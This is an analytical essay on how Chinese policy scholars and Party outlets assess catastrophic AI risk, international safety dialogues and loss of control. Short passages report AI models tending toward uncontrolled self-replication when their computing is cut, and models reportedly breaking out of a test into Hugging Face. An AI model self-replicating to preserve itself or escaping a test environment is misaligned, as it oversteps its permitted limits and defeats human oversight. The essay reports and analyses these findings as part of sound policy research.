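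Chips may also be a weaker bargaining tool than they were in 2024. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under license, and Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to develop their own. If he is right, offering more H200s would gain Washington little, and it would have to offer better chips, which is the concession it least wants to make. The idea of using chips as a bargaining tool persists anyway because, as long as the trade negotiators also handle AI, the officials who discuss safety will work alongside those who bargain over chips.

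## How Chinese policy scholars assess catastrophic risk

On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public meeting called "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation" on Capitol Hill. Xue Lan spoke there alongside Zeng Yi, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Sanders said that countries had come together to prevent nuclear war and fight pandemics, and asked Xue whether they had done the same for AI.

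Xue replied that they had tried, but "not enough and not very effective". I-AIIG's transcript records three reasons: people may not see AI's risks coming or understand how the systems behave, the technology changes faster than the rules, and rivalry makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together. He suggested that China and the United States work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

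In the transcript, Xue does not estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and Sanders does not ask him to. Xue uses neither "extinction" nor "existential". The only prospect he calls "frightening" is a world in which a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing. Zeng was much blunter, telling the meeting that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence from endangering humanity, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American advocacy group.

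I-AIIG's news report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), attributes a stronger view to Xue than the transcript does. According to the report, all four speakers considered uncontrollable AI plausible and thought current assessments might underestimate the danger. The report also mentions Xue's "safe zones" for joint research, which are not in the transcript, so the transcript may be incomplete.

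In his July interview with *People's Daily*, Xue divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control "the most concerning". He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear. According to Pekingnology's translation, he also said that AI must never start improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it might become. He said this when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, but he did not say whether he favored one.

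Runaway self-improvement could be one of the irreversible harms that agile governance handles badly. Xue says advance preparation is essential, but he did not say on either occasion what evidence would justify stopping a project.

### Fu Ying's case for cooperation

Fu Ying argued for joint work on AI safety at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. She said that the United States leads in developing frontier technology and China leads in applying AI in the real economy, so combining their strengths would offer the best hope of using AI safely. According to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, she treated geopolitical interference as a separate layer of the safety problem. According to the headline of Fu (2025), *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, the two countries will then "find a way to keep AI under control".

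Fu was less hopeful that China and the United States would cooperate. Zhao reports in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that she called the prospects bleak. In her essay on Henry Kissinger, Fu mainly blames American policy and warns that humanity will suffer if cooperation fails.

Cooperation between the United States and China may be necessary but not enough. If Zeng is right that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, two friendly governments could still lose control of it. Combining American models with Chinese manufacturing could also spread a dangerous system faster, unless the two countries agreed on safety tests first.

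Fu's support for open-source AI raises a similar difficulty. She argued in Paris that openness has risks but helps people find and fix security flaws, and that large companies' opaque models are more worrying. Yoshua Bengio, on the same panel, agreed that openness makes flaws easier to find but feared that criminals would use the models. His objection is stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

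At Munich in February 2026, Fu's center, CISS, was more visible on catastrophic AI risk than she was. Her reflections on the security conference, as summarized in China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026), cover Europe, Washington and China's diplomatic opportunities but not this risk. CISS and Brookings held the 14th round of their talks in Munich and discussed loss of control. CISS and I-AIIG also helped host a workshop on preparing for crises caused by advanced AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

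### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Xue and Fu have both signed joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in October 2023. The organizers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists the signatories of the first four statements, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

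| Meeting | Signatures of Xue, Fu and Zeng | What the statement asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Zeng | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Xue, Fu, Zeng | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Xue, Fu, Zeng | International emergency agreements, safety guarantees for advanced AI, and research on verifying safety claims |
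| Shanghai, July 2025 | Fu; Xue attended | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body helps to verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | None named in Tsinghua's account | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The list for Shanghai marks only Fu as a signatory and omits even Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the most prominent scientists there. It is probably incomplete, so Xue may also have signed. Tsinghua's account of London names two scientists, Yao and Zhang, but no policy scholar from the university.

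The Beijing statement is the strongest that Xue and Fu have signed. Its stated aim is to prevent "catastrophic and existential risks", terms that Xue avoided in the Capitol Hill transcript. A signature alone is weak evidence of a person's views, but Xue's later warning in *People's Daily* about self-improving AI matches one of the Beijing red lines.

After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organizers, who have an interest in reporting a favorable response, say that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but they do not name the officials or describe any resulting policy.

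### Dong Ting's doubts about ranking the risks

Dong Ting of CISS thinks there is a deeper reason why such statements fail to produce cooperation. Scientists and officials agree that AI may threaten human survival, sign declarations and then go back to competing. If the threat is truly existential, Dong asks, "why can't even survival unite humanity?"

Dong first argues that the risks of AI are harder to measure than those of nuclear weapons or climate change. Nuclear weapons have known blast and radiation effects, and scientists can track indicators of climate change. For AI, nobody can convince everyone that the greatest risk is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else. Governments and companies can therefore compete to define the risk, and the winner will influence rules, markets and the balance of power.

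Dong argues that American warnings about frontier models make Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. In Dong's view, Europe's focus on ethics uses its experience in regulating data, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong's inclusion of China in this analysis is notable because the essay was written for a state newspaper, *China Daily*.

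Dong says practical safeguards remain essential and does not claim that the dangers are imaginary, but considers a single worldwide framework neither achievable nor necessary. Dong prefers "competitive governance laboratories" in which countries try different rules and learn from one another.

Knowing who benefits from a warning doesn't show whether it is true. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take seriously Anthropic's warning that AI could escape human control, but without letting it entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing. Some people also give warnings that do not fit their supposed national interest. Zeng has no stake in Silicon Valley, and many Western scientists signed the 2024 Venice statement, which called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase Dong treats as China's.

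Measurement is also improving. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 language models in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as a cut in their computing resources. AI Safety in China reports that more than half showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication". Governments can check and debate the results of such a test, although it can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

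Qi Haotian's point about the military rivalry explains Dong's puzzle more simply, since two rivals can recognize a common danger and still react to each other. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published by the Geneva security policy center GCSP, argues that self-preservation could still lead such rivals to cooperate, even where formal regulation is hard to achieve. Dong's plan for competing laboratories works only if a failure stays local. Countries can learn from one another's mistakes with misleading advertisements, but the first uncontrolled superintelligence could harm them all.

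Beijing has expressed a harsher version of Dong's suspicion. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some of that year's warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

### Misuse, unequal access and jobs

Some scholars focus on people who might use AI to cause harm. In an essay on biological security, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, argues that AI makes it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials, especially after someone removes a model's safety training. She adds that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding way to verify compliance. Jiang (2026) of Fudan reported from Munich that American and European experts were increasingly worried about misuse by non-state groups, although that describes their priorities more than Jiang's.

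The argument for prioritizing misuse is that attackers already exist and today's models can help them. The London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It called for laws requiring tests before release, and for delaying the release of models that crossed agreed thresholds. It also recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA and removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data.

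However, the London statement also describes the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning about loss of control, and recommends preparing before such abilities appear. One can therefore consider misuse more urgent and still consider loss of control worse. The two dangers can also overlap, since a criminal might release an autonomous system that nobody can stop.

Fudan's center gives more attention to unequal access. In a July 2026 report, CGAIG says that a few countries and companies have most of the advantages in computing power, data, models and standards, while many developing countries face high costs, weak support for local languages and little say over the rules. These problems affect far more people today than loss of control does. But equal access would not protect anyone from a system that escaped control, and spreading powerful models more widely could help attackers.

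The London statement partly answers that objection. It asks governments to pay particular attention to regions with weak biological security, because an outbreak there could threaten everyone. Helping poorer countries build laboratories and train inspectors would promote both fairness and safety, while giving them unrestricted access to the strongest models might not.

The argument that mass unemployment is the greatest risk is less developed. Dong lists it as a candidate but gives no reason to rank it above the others. Sun Chenghao of CISS wants it on the agenda for talks with Washington. The strongest reason to rank it first would be that employers can replace workers with ordinary software, without any breakthrough toward superintelligence. The counterargument is that a government can retrain or support people who lose their jobs, but may be unable to reverse a loss of control.

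### A ministry think tank's ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry, not a university institute, but it helps write China's AI standards and tests Chinese models. Its 58-page report of November 2025 explicitly prioritizes risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

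| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Loss of control or self-awareness in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

According to AI Safety in China, the report assigns high priority only to severe and likely risks that current systems already pose, but gives no examples. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

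CAICT's ranking makes sense for an agency that must decide what to inspect this year, because it can measure today's problems but can't test a superintelligence that doesn't exist. When it tested 15 Chinese coding models, for example, it found that people without expertise could obtain working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

The method works less well for assessing catastrophic risk. Immature technology is a main reason that loss of control seems unlikely soon, so the report partly counts the same fact twice. A less likely event can also carry more risk than a likelier one if its harm is great enough. For example, if a data leak has a 50 percent chance of harming 1,000 people this year and a runaway system has a one-in-10,000 chance of harming 100 million, the expected harm is 500 people from the leak and 10,000 from the runaway system.

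More recent evidence also suggests that loss of control needs attention now. In May 2026, Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, reported that protection against misuse was improving in the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The newsletter also lists an August update in which Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its annual report on AI safety in China on 14 July.

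### A legal power to stop AI

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led work on one of the draft AI laws, reaches a more demanding conclusion than CAICT. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarized in late 2025, he cites scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

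Xue leaves open who could order a project to stop. Zhou wants the State Council to have a legal "safety valve", a power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Zhou would attach strict conditions, because officials might otherwise use the power against a company for unrelated reasons.

Writing those conditions would be difficult. If the State Council had to wait for proof that a system was out of control, it could act too late, but if a vague suspicion were enough, it could stop almost anything. A Chinese suspension would also not affect laboratories abroad. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

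Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University's law school propose a less drastic first step, a permanent center to assess open-source models by their abilities and how widely they could spread. They think these models do not urgently need regulation now, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. The center's assessments could give officials a basis for deciding when to intervene.

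### Surveys and counts

No one seems to have published a survey of Chinese policy scholars on catastrophic risk, or a count of how often their journals discuss loss of control. RAND's study of Chinese military journals is no substitute, because it drew heavily on engineering journals. A wider count would also need carefully chosen search terms, because Tsinghua CISS notes that Chinese writing has no established definition of loss of control for AI.

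*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) is the closest thing to a survey of experts. It collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries and found that experts in each worried about artificial general intelligence, an "intelligence explosion" and loss of human control. This shows that some Chinese experts have these concerns, but not how common the concerns are. Collecting statements underrepresents experts who say nothing about extreme risks, and public statements may differ from what people say in private.

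*Survey* reports a poll of students that collected 1,028 valid responses, split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do society more good than harm, 7 percent thought the harms could be greater, and 12 percent were neutral or unsure. These students study near some of the scholars in this debate, but they are not experts. They could also expect AI to be beneficial overall and still fear a small chance of catastrophe.

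Almost 60 percent of the respondents were men. The universities do not publish their gender ratios, so the researchers estimated them from indirect evidence and decided not to adjust the results, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. In an online discussion of the poll, one of the researchers said that Chinese respondents consistently report less concern about AI than Westerners do, but acknowledged that there is much less data from China.

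### Has concern grown since 2023?

Public expressions of concern have grown. Xue and Fu did not sign the first dialogue's statement in October 2023 but signed the next one, in Beijing, five months later. However, this may only be because the organizers invited more policy experts to the Beijing meeting.

Changes in an institution's publications over time are better evidence because they do not depend on who attended a meeting. In November 2025, a World Internet Conference report co-led by Zeng discussed advanced AI much more than the conference's earlier publications had, and proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments. In February 2026, CAICT added loss of control and deception to the safety tests it had launched in 2024. The two groups behind the draft AI laws also began to stress extreme risks in early 2026, and one asked developers to guard against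 catastrophes caused by loss of control.

These changes have limits. Official sessions at the World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI, and CAICT's test plans for the first half of 2026 covered only some of its new categories. AI Safety in China also specifically collects statements about risk, so it will find more of them as Chinese scholars write more about AI in general. A higher count would be evidence of growing concern only if extreme risks also took up a larger share of that writing.

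Scholars also have more official support for raising the subject. MIRI quotes Xi Jinping telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and that November a Party journal published an essay on the danger. Some scholars may have become more worried since 2023, while others may have had the same worries then and now feel safer publishing them.

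Xiao Qian of CISS sees growing agreement in industry as well. In her September article, she notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety testing and responsible deployment.

Chinese officials' priorities may not have changed as much. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In August 2026, Graylin and colleagues wrote that Chinese authorities still focused mainly on controlling information. Graylin's group expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thought joint work against people who misuse AI was more likely to succeed.

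A month later, China issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own development, according to Thorbecke. That brings official guidance closer to Xue's concern about self-improvement, but companies may not act on it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed earlier international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

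## What academic writing reveals about official positions

Inferring Beijing's views from a Chinese professor's can mislead. Foreign analysts often do it because Chinese officials seldom explain their reasoning in public, while professors publish articles and answer questions. In 2025, for example, Dong Ting of CISS described "existential risks" as the American way of talking about AI. A reader who took Dong to be speaking for the government would have concluded that Beijing gave the idea little weight. But in November 2026 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

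### Three ways to read a professor

Some observers assume that scholars speak for the state. About two weeks after Xue Lan and Zeng Yi appeared at Bernie Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) portrayed Beijing as working through the senator. The American advocacy group MIRI makes the same assumption in a friendlier way in its July 2026 memo, which lists statements by Chinese leaders and professors together as signals "from China". The assumption has some basis, because Chinese think tanks must keep their messages to foreigners in line with official positions.

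Others think scholars float ideas that the state is considering. R. David Edelman, of the American team in the Brookings talks, values unofficial dialogue partly because governments can disown ideas that experts try out. China has a well-known precedent from 1991, when a Shanghai newspaper published four articles praising economic reform under the name Huang Fuping. *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (Tsai and Kao 2013) explains that this was the pen name of a team of three, including a deputy editor of *People's Daily* and a member of the Shanghai Party committee's research office. The articles set off a debate between conservatives and reformers, which made it easier for Deng Xiaoping to push for reform on his tour of southern China the next year. However, none of the three writers was a professor.

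The last possibility is that scholars argue for their own views within limits. Wu's phrase "guided autonomy" describes this position, and Sheehan's account of how China makes AI rules is also consistent with it. The three readings lead to different predictions.

| | Speaking for the state | Floating official ideas | Own views within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disagreement among scholars | Rare | Common until officials decide | Common and lasting, except on forbidden subjects |
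| When an idea appears | With the official text or after it | Shortly before the official text | At any time |
| Proposals that officials don't adopt | Very few | Scholars drop them | Many, and some scholars keep repeating them |

Scholars at Chinese universities often disagree publicly with the government or each other on technical and legal questions about AI. Gregory Gordon of Peking University wants a much wider ban on autonomous weapons than the government does. Xiao Qian and Lu Chuanying contradicted each other about artificial general intelligence in front of an American audience. But public disagreement is hard to find on chip controls and the Chinese military's own programs. The same professor can therefore be a good guide to official thinking on some subjects but not others.

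### Five clues

Analysts usually begin with the author's official posts. Zeng sits on the science ministry's expert committee, which makes his opinions more interesting than those of a professor with no such seat. But such a post shows little more than that officials can hear a scholar's views. MIRI notes that Zeng also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and Beijing has treated calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

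The outlet often matters more. According to Tsai and Kao, *People's Daily* has three levels of commentary. The first is editorials and staff commentators' articles, which directly reflect the views of the Party's propaganda department. The second is longer articles by the newspaper's writing teams, under pen names that sound like a person's name, and the third is contributions from readers. Each pen name belongs to a particular office. China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) describes "Zhong Sheng" as the name for important pieces on international affairs, and *Pseudonyms With Chinese Characteristics* (Gitter and Fang, 2017) traces "Guo Ping" to the internet regulator.

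Gitter and Fang earlier advised reading such commentary alongside leaders' statements. Their later article, *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* (2018), argues that such commentary accurately transmits the Party's views. Their method was designed for official commentary, but a professor's signed article is not written on behalf of an official body. In January 2026, for example, a commentator for *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng about superintelligence. The newspaper chose the subject and the guest, which shows that the subject was acceptable, but the answers were Zeng's own. An article on an English-language site is even weaker evidence of official positions, because its author may be writing mainly to persuade foreigners.

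When a text exists in both Chinese and English, the two versions are worth comparing. The English version of the document that the China AI Safety and Development Association presented in Paris contained "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese version did not. The Chinese version of a text is normally the better guide to what its supporters would defend in China.

Analysts also look for phrases from leaders' speeches. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the translation MIRI quotes. A week later a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website repeated the whole list in the same order. A match shows that the writer is following the leader. Passages without a match deserve more attention because the writer or an editor chose to include them.

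Timing can also suggest that scholars influenced an official text, if an idea appeared in academic work first. The expert committee's 2021 phrase about human control may be an example. But timing is weak evidence of influence when officials had other sources for the idea, as they did for the 2024 nuclear statement.

### Who wrote the *Qiushi* essay

The essay, on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, appeared on 16 November 2026 in that year's 22nd issue of *Qiushi*, a journal of the Party's Central Committee. In 2025, The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* called *Qiushi* the most authoritative Party journal.

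The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), is probably a pen name and lists no post or employer. Its two characters are also the last two of Zheng Qingyuan (郑青原), the name on four conservative articles in *People's Daily* in October 2010. A scholar at a government think tank told Tsai and Kao that Hu Jintao, then China's leader, had organized the writing team behind them. The resemblance could be deliberate or a coincidence, and it does not identify the essay's author. Like most writing teams' articles, the essay raises a problem, analyzes it and then solves it, but many other essays do too.

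The byline gives the essay less authority than some other articles in the journal. The contents list of a September issue (求是, 2026) has separate labels for pieces by the editorial department and by staff commentators, and Qing Yuan's essay carries neither. Tsai and Kao identify another pen name, Qiu Shi, as the one commonly thought to express the editors' views. The essay went through editing at a leading Party journal, but it is not marked as a statement by the Central Committee or even by the editors, and nothing shows that an academic wrote it.

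### What it contains

The warning is a single sentence in the first of three parts, at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that shortens the time for decisions. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect during an "intelligence explosion", and that there could even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

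Most of the essay concerns other problems. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture investment in AI. According to the essay, international rules take years to negotiate, and the UN struggles to coordinate the many separate forums. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs.

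The proposed remedies are mild compared with the danger. They include better tools for detecting risks, rules that each country can adapt, and help for developing countries. Because rival governments won't agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. The essay mentions red lines but does not name any, and it does not propose slowing AI development.

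### Comparing the wording

The passage on control comes from Xi. It repeats the four-part list from his July speech, then his call to keep AI always under human control. The warning about human survival does not appear in the parts of the speech that MIRI quotes, though they do mention loss of control.

Academics had been making the point since at least Gao Wen's 2021 paper. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that the risk of AI causing human extinction would exist in both the short and the long term. In a 2024 interview, which MIRI also quotes, Zeng said many people believed superintelligence would compete with humans for resources "and even endanger human survival". In June 2026 Fudan University's AI governance center published a report on superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026).

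Qing Yuan's wording is too general to trace to any of these texts. It was also not entirely new in official documents, since the 2025 safety framework had already described an AI that might compete with humanity for control.

The difference from *Qiushi*'s own earlier coverage is clearer. The July website commentary, written after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also discussed a threat to human survival. But it attributed that view to Elon Musk and included the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people are projecting their own behavior onto machines. In September, the state-owned *Global Times* reported that three researchers at the AI company Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity, according to Cowhig's translation in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Qing Yuan does not attribute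 the warning to anyone or offer an opposing view.

The translation of *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) is open to dispute because *baofa* can mean an outbreak or a burst. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, an August column on the Sina Finance website, uses a different term, *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), for the technical idea of AI rapidly improving itself. Qing Yuan may have meant only a period of fast progress, but writes elsewhere in the essay that advanced AI agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes the technical meaning likely. The threat to human survival is explicit in either translation.

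### Sheehan's reading and its rival

Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026). The 2025 safety framework used language nearly as strong, but it was technical guidance and did not appear in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal. In 2025, *Qiushi* had described artificial general intelligence as a tool, The Economist reported.

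The same post mentions a rival reading, that the essay expresses only the journal's view and no change of policy. This reading is compatible with Sheehan's description, which does not require a change of policy, but the two differ on how much attention the sentence deserves.

Later events offer limited evidence of the official position. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published an extract with the survival warning unchanged, so the warning was not a slip that editors quickly regretted. By contrast, Peking University's 2022 report on technological decoupling disappeared within a week. The extract consists of the essay's first part, so its readers saw the dangers without the mild remedies. But when Xi met Trump three days after the essay appeared, he used the older phrase about human control rather than the language of survival, according to the Chinese account.

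The journal most likely published the essay because Party editors now consider it acceptable to describe AI as a threat to human survival. This gives scholars more room to discuss the threat and officials a text to cite if they want stricter rules. Its publication does not show that the leadership plans to restrict AI development. If the essay was meant to prepare for such restrictions, similar language should appear in a speech by Xi or a State Council document during 2027.

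### A proposal that led nowhere

Clues to official positions are of little use if they only ever confirm a guess, so it helps to test them on a case where the guess would have been wrong. One such case is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' 2023 model law, which proposed an AI agency and permits for risky activities. Researchers at a state body wrote it in Chinese for a domestic audience, two months after the State Council had promised an AI law. An analyst could reasonably have inferred that Beijing was leaning toward a permit system.

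Officials may have rejected the proposal or may still be considering it, but they have not acted on it in more than three years. The clues about posts and timing were misleading because the government had committed to the subject but not to any particular answer. Wording would have been a better guide, because no official phrase matched the proposal's main features, the agency and the permits. The State Council had announced a law without endorsing either.

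A smaller example concerns where global cooperation on AI should begin. In January 2026, Jia and Wang (2026) recommended starting with technical safety standards, which they considered the lowest common denominator among states, in *Governing AI before it governs us*, an article for the English-language *China Daily*. Ten months later, Qing Yuan wanted to start with climate, health and disaster relief. But by then Chinese diplomats had agreed with Washington on a channel for AI incidents, which is closer to what Jia and Wang wanted. Even the Party's leading journal can therefore be an imperfect guide to what the government does.

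### Promising signals, or a different meaning of safety?

MIRI's memo makes the optimistic case. The first seven of its 12 entries quote Chinese leaders, diplomats or international declarations. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in Davos in 2025 that reckless competition among countries could turn into a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that humans must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. These are official statements, so the speakers clearly represent the government.

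All the references to extinction, human survival and "existential" risk are in the last five entries, which are about scholars or the association they built. MIRI's evidence therefore shows that officials worry about control and want to cooperate, while some professors worry about extinction. By putting both in one list, the memo makes the government sound more alarmed than it does in its own statements. MIRI also writes that Xue has expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but the remark it quotes from him is about fragmented international agreements. His signature on the 2024 Beijing statement would have been better evidence.

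Alex Colville of the China Media Project raised a different objection in 2025, arguing that Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were too quick to see Chinese and Western ideas of safety converging. Companies must meet the internet regulator's standard to launch a model in China. The version that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. A body that helped draft the standard also helped prepare sample questions, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

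Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen suggested some but added similar praise. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standard, so they probably understood "safety" to include political control.

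This is good evidence about what Chinese regulators test first. It does not show that Chinese officials don't care about losing control of AI, because a government can fear both that and dissent. Colville's objection also has less force against the *Qiushi* sentence than against a general promise of "safety", because an AI that develops its own goals and threatens human survival is not a problem of political content.

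At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Alvin Graylin and colleagues from the Asia Society, an American organization, found that both sides were partly right. Paul Triolo reported a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But people close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. AI companies generally treated safety as complying with government rules. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

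Graylin's sources are unnamed and spoke four months before the *Qiushi* essay, but they describe daily practice, which readers cannot learn from a leader's speech. Official statements are a good guide to what Chinese diplomats will discuss abroad, but the regulator's standard is a better guide to what a Chinese company must do before it releases a model. Graylin found unprompted support for an international safety-testing standard modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a proposal could interest Chinese experts long before it changes what regulators enforce.

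### The bias of reading in English

The 18 footnotes in MIRI's memo appear to cite only English-language texts. That makes the memo easy for Americans to check, but other people had already chosen which Chinese views an English reader would see, and their choices can be unrepresentative even if everyone is honest. Chinese ministries translate the speeches they want foreigners to hear. Scholars who write in English tend to be those who travel, join dialogues and know their hosts' concerns. Newsletters then choose articles that will interest their subscribers, as Pekingnology (2026) did with Xue's interview on the risks of AI.

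A group that worries about extinction will look for Chinese scholars who share its concern and will repeatedly find Zeng, who is the main subject of two of MIRI's 12 entries and appears in two more. An analyst of the Chinese military will instead translate articles on drone swarms and form a much darker view, though both sets of quotations can be accurate.

Translation also removes clues. Translators have to render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security", which hides the ambiguity at the center of Colville's dispute with Sheehan. Pen names with different Chinese characters can also look identical in English. The July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website is by Zhong Yan (钟言), while *People's Daily*'s art and literature department uses the pen name Zhong Yan (仲言). A reader who saw only the English could attribute the commentary to the wrong institution.

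Reading more translations won't correct this bias if the same people choose them. A better method is to choose an outlet first and then read everything it publishes on the subject. A researcher could collect every article on AI in *Qiushi* since 2023 and record which ones mention loss of control, which mention human survival, and how much space each gives to industry, jobs and rivalry with the United States. This would show whether Qing Yuan's sentence is part of a trend, and it would cover articles no foreign reader has had a reason to translate.
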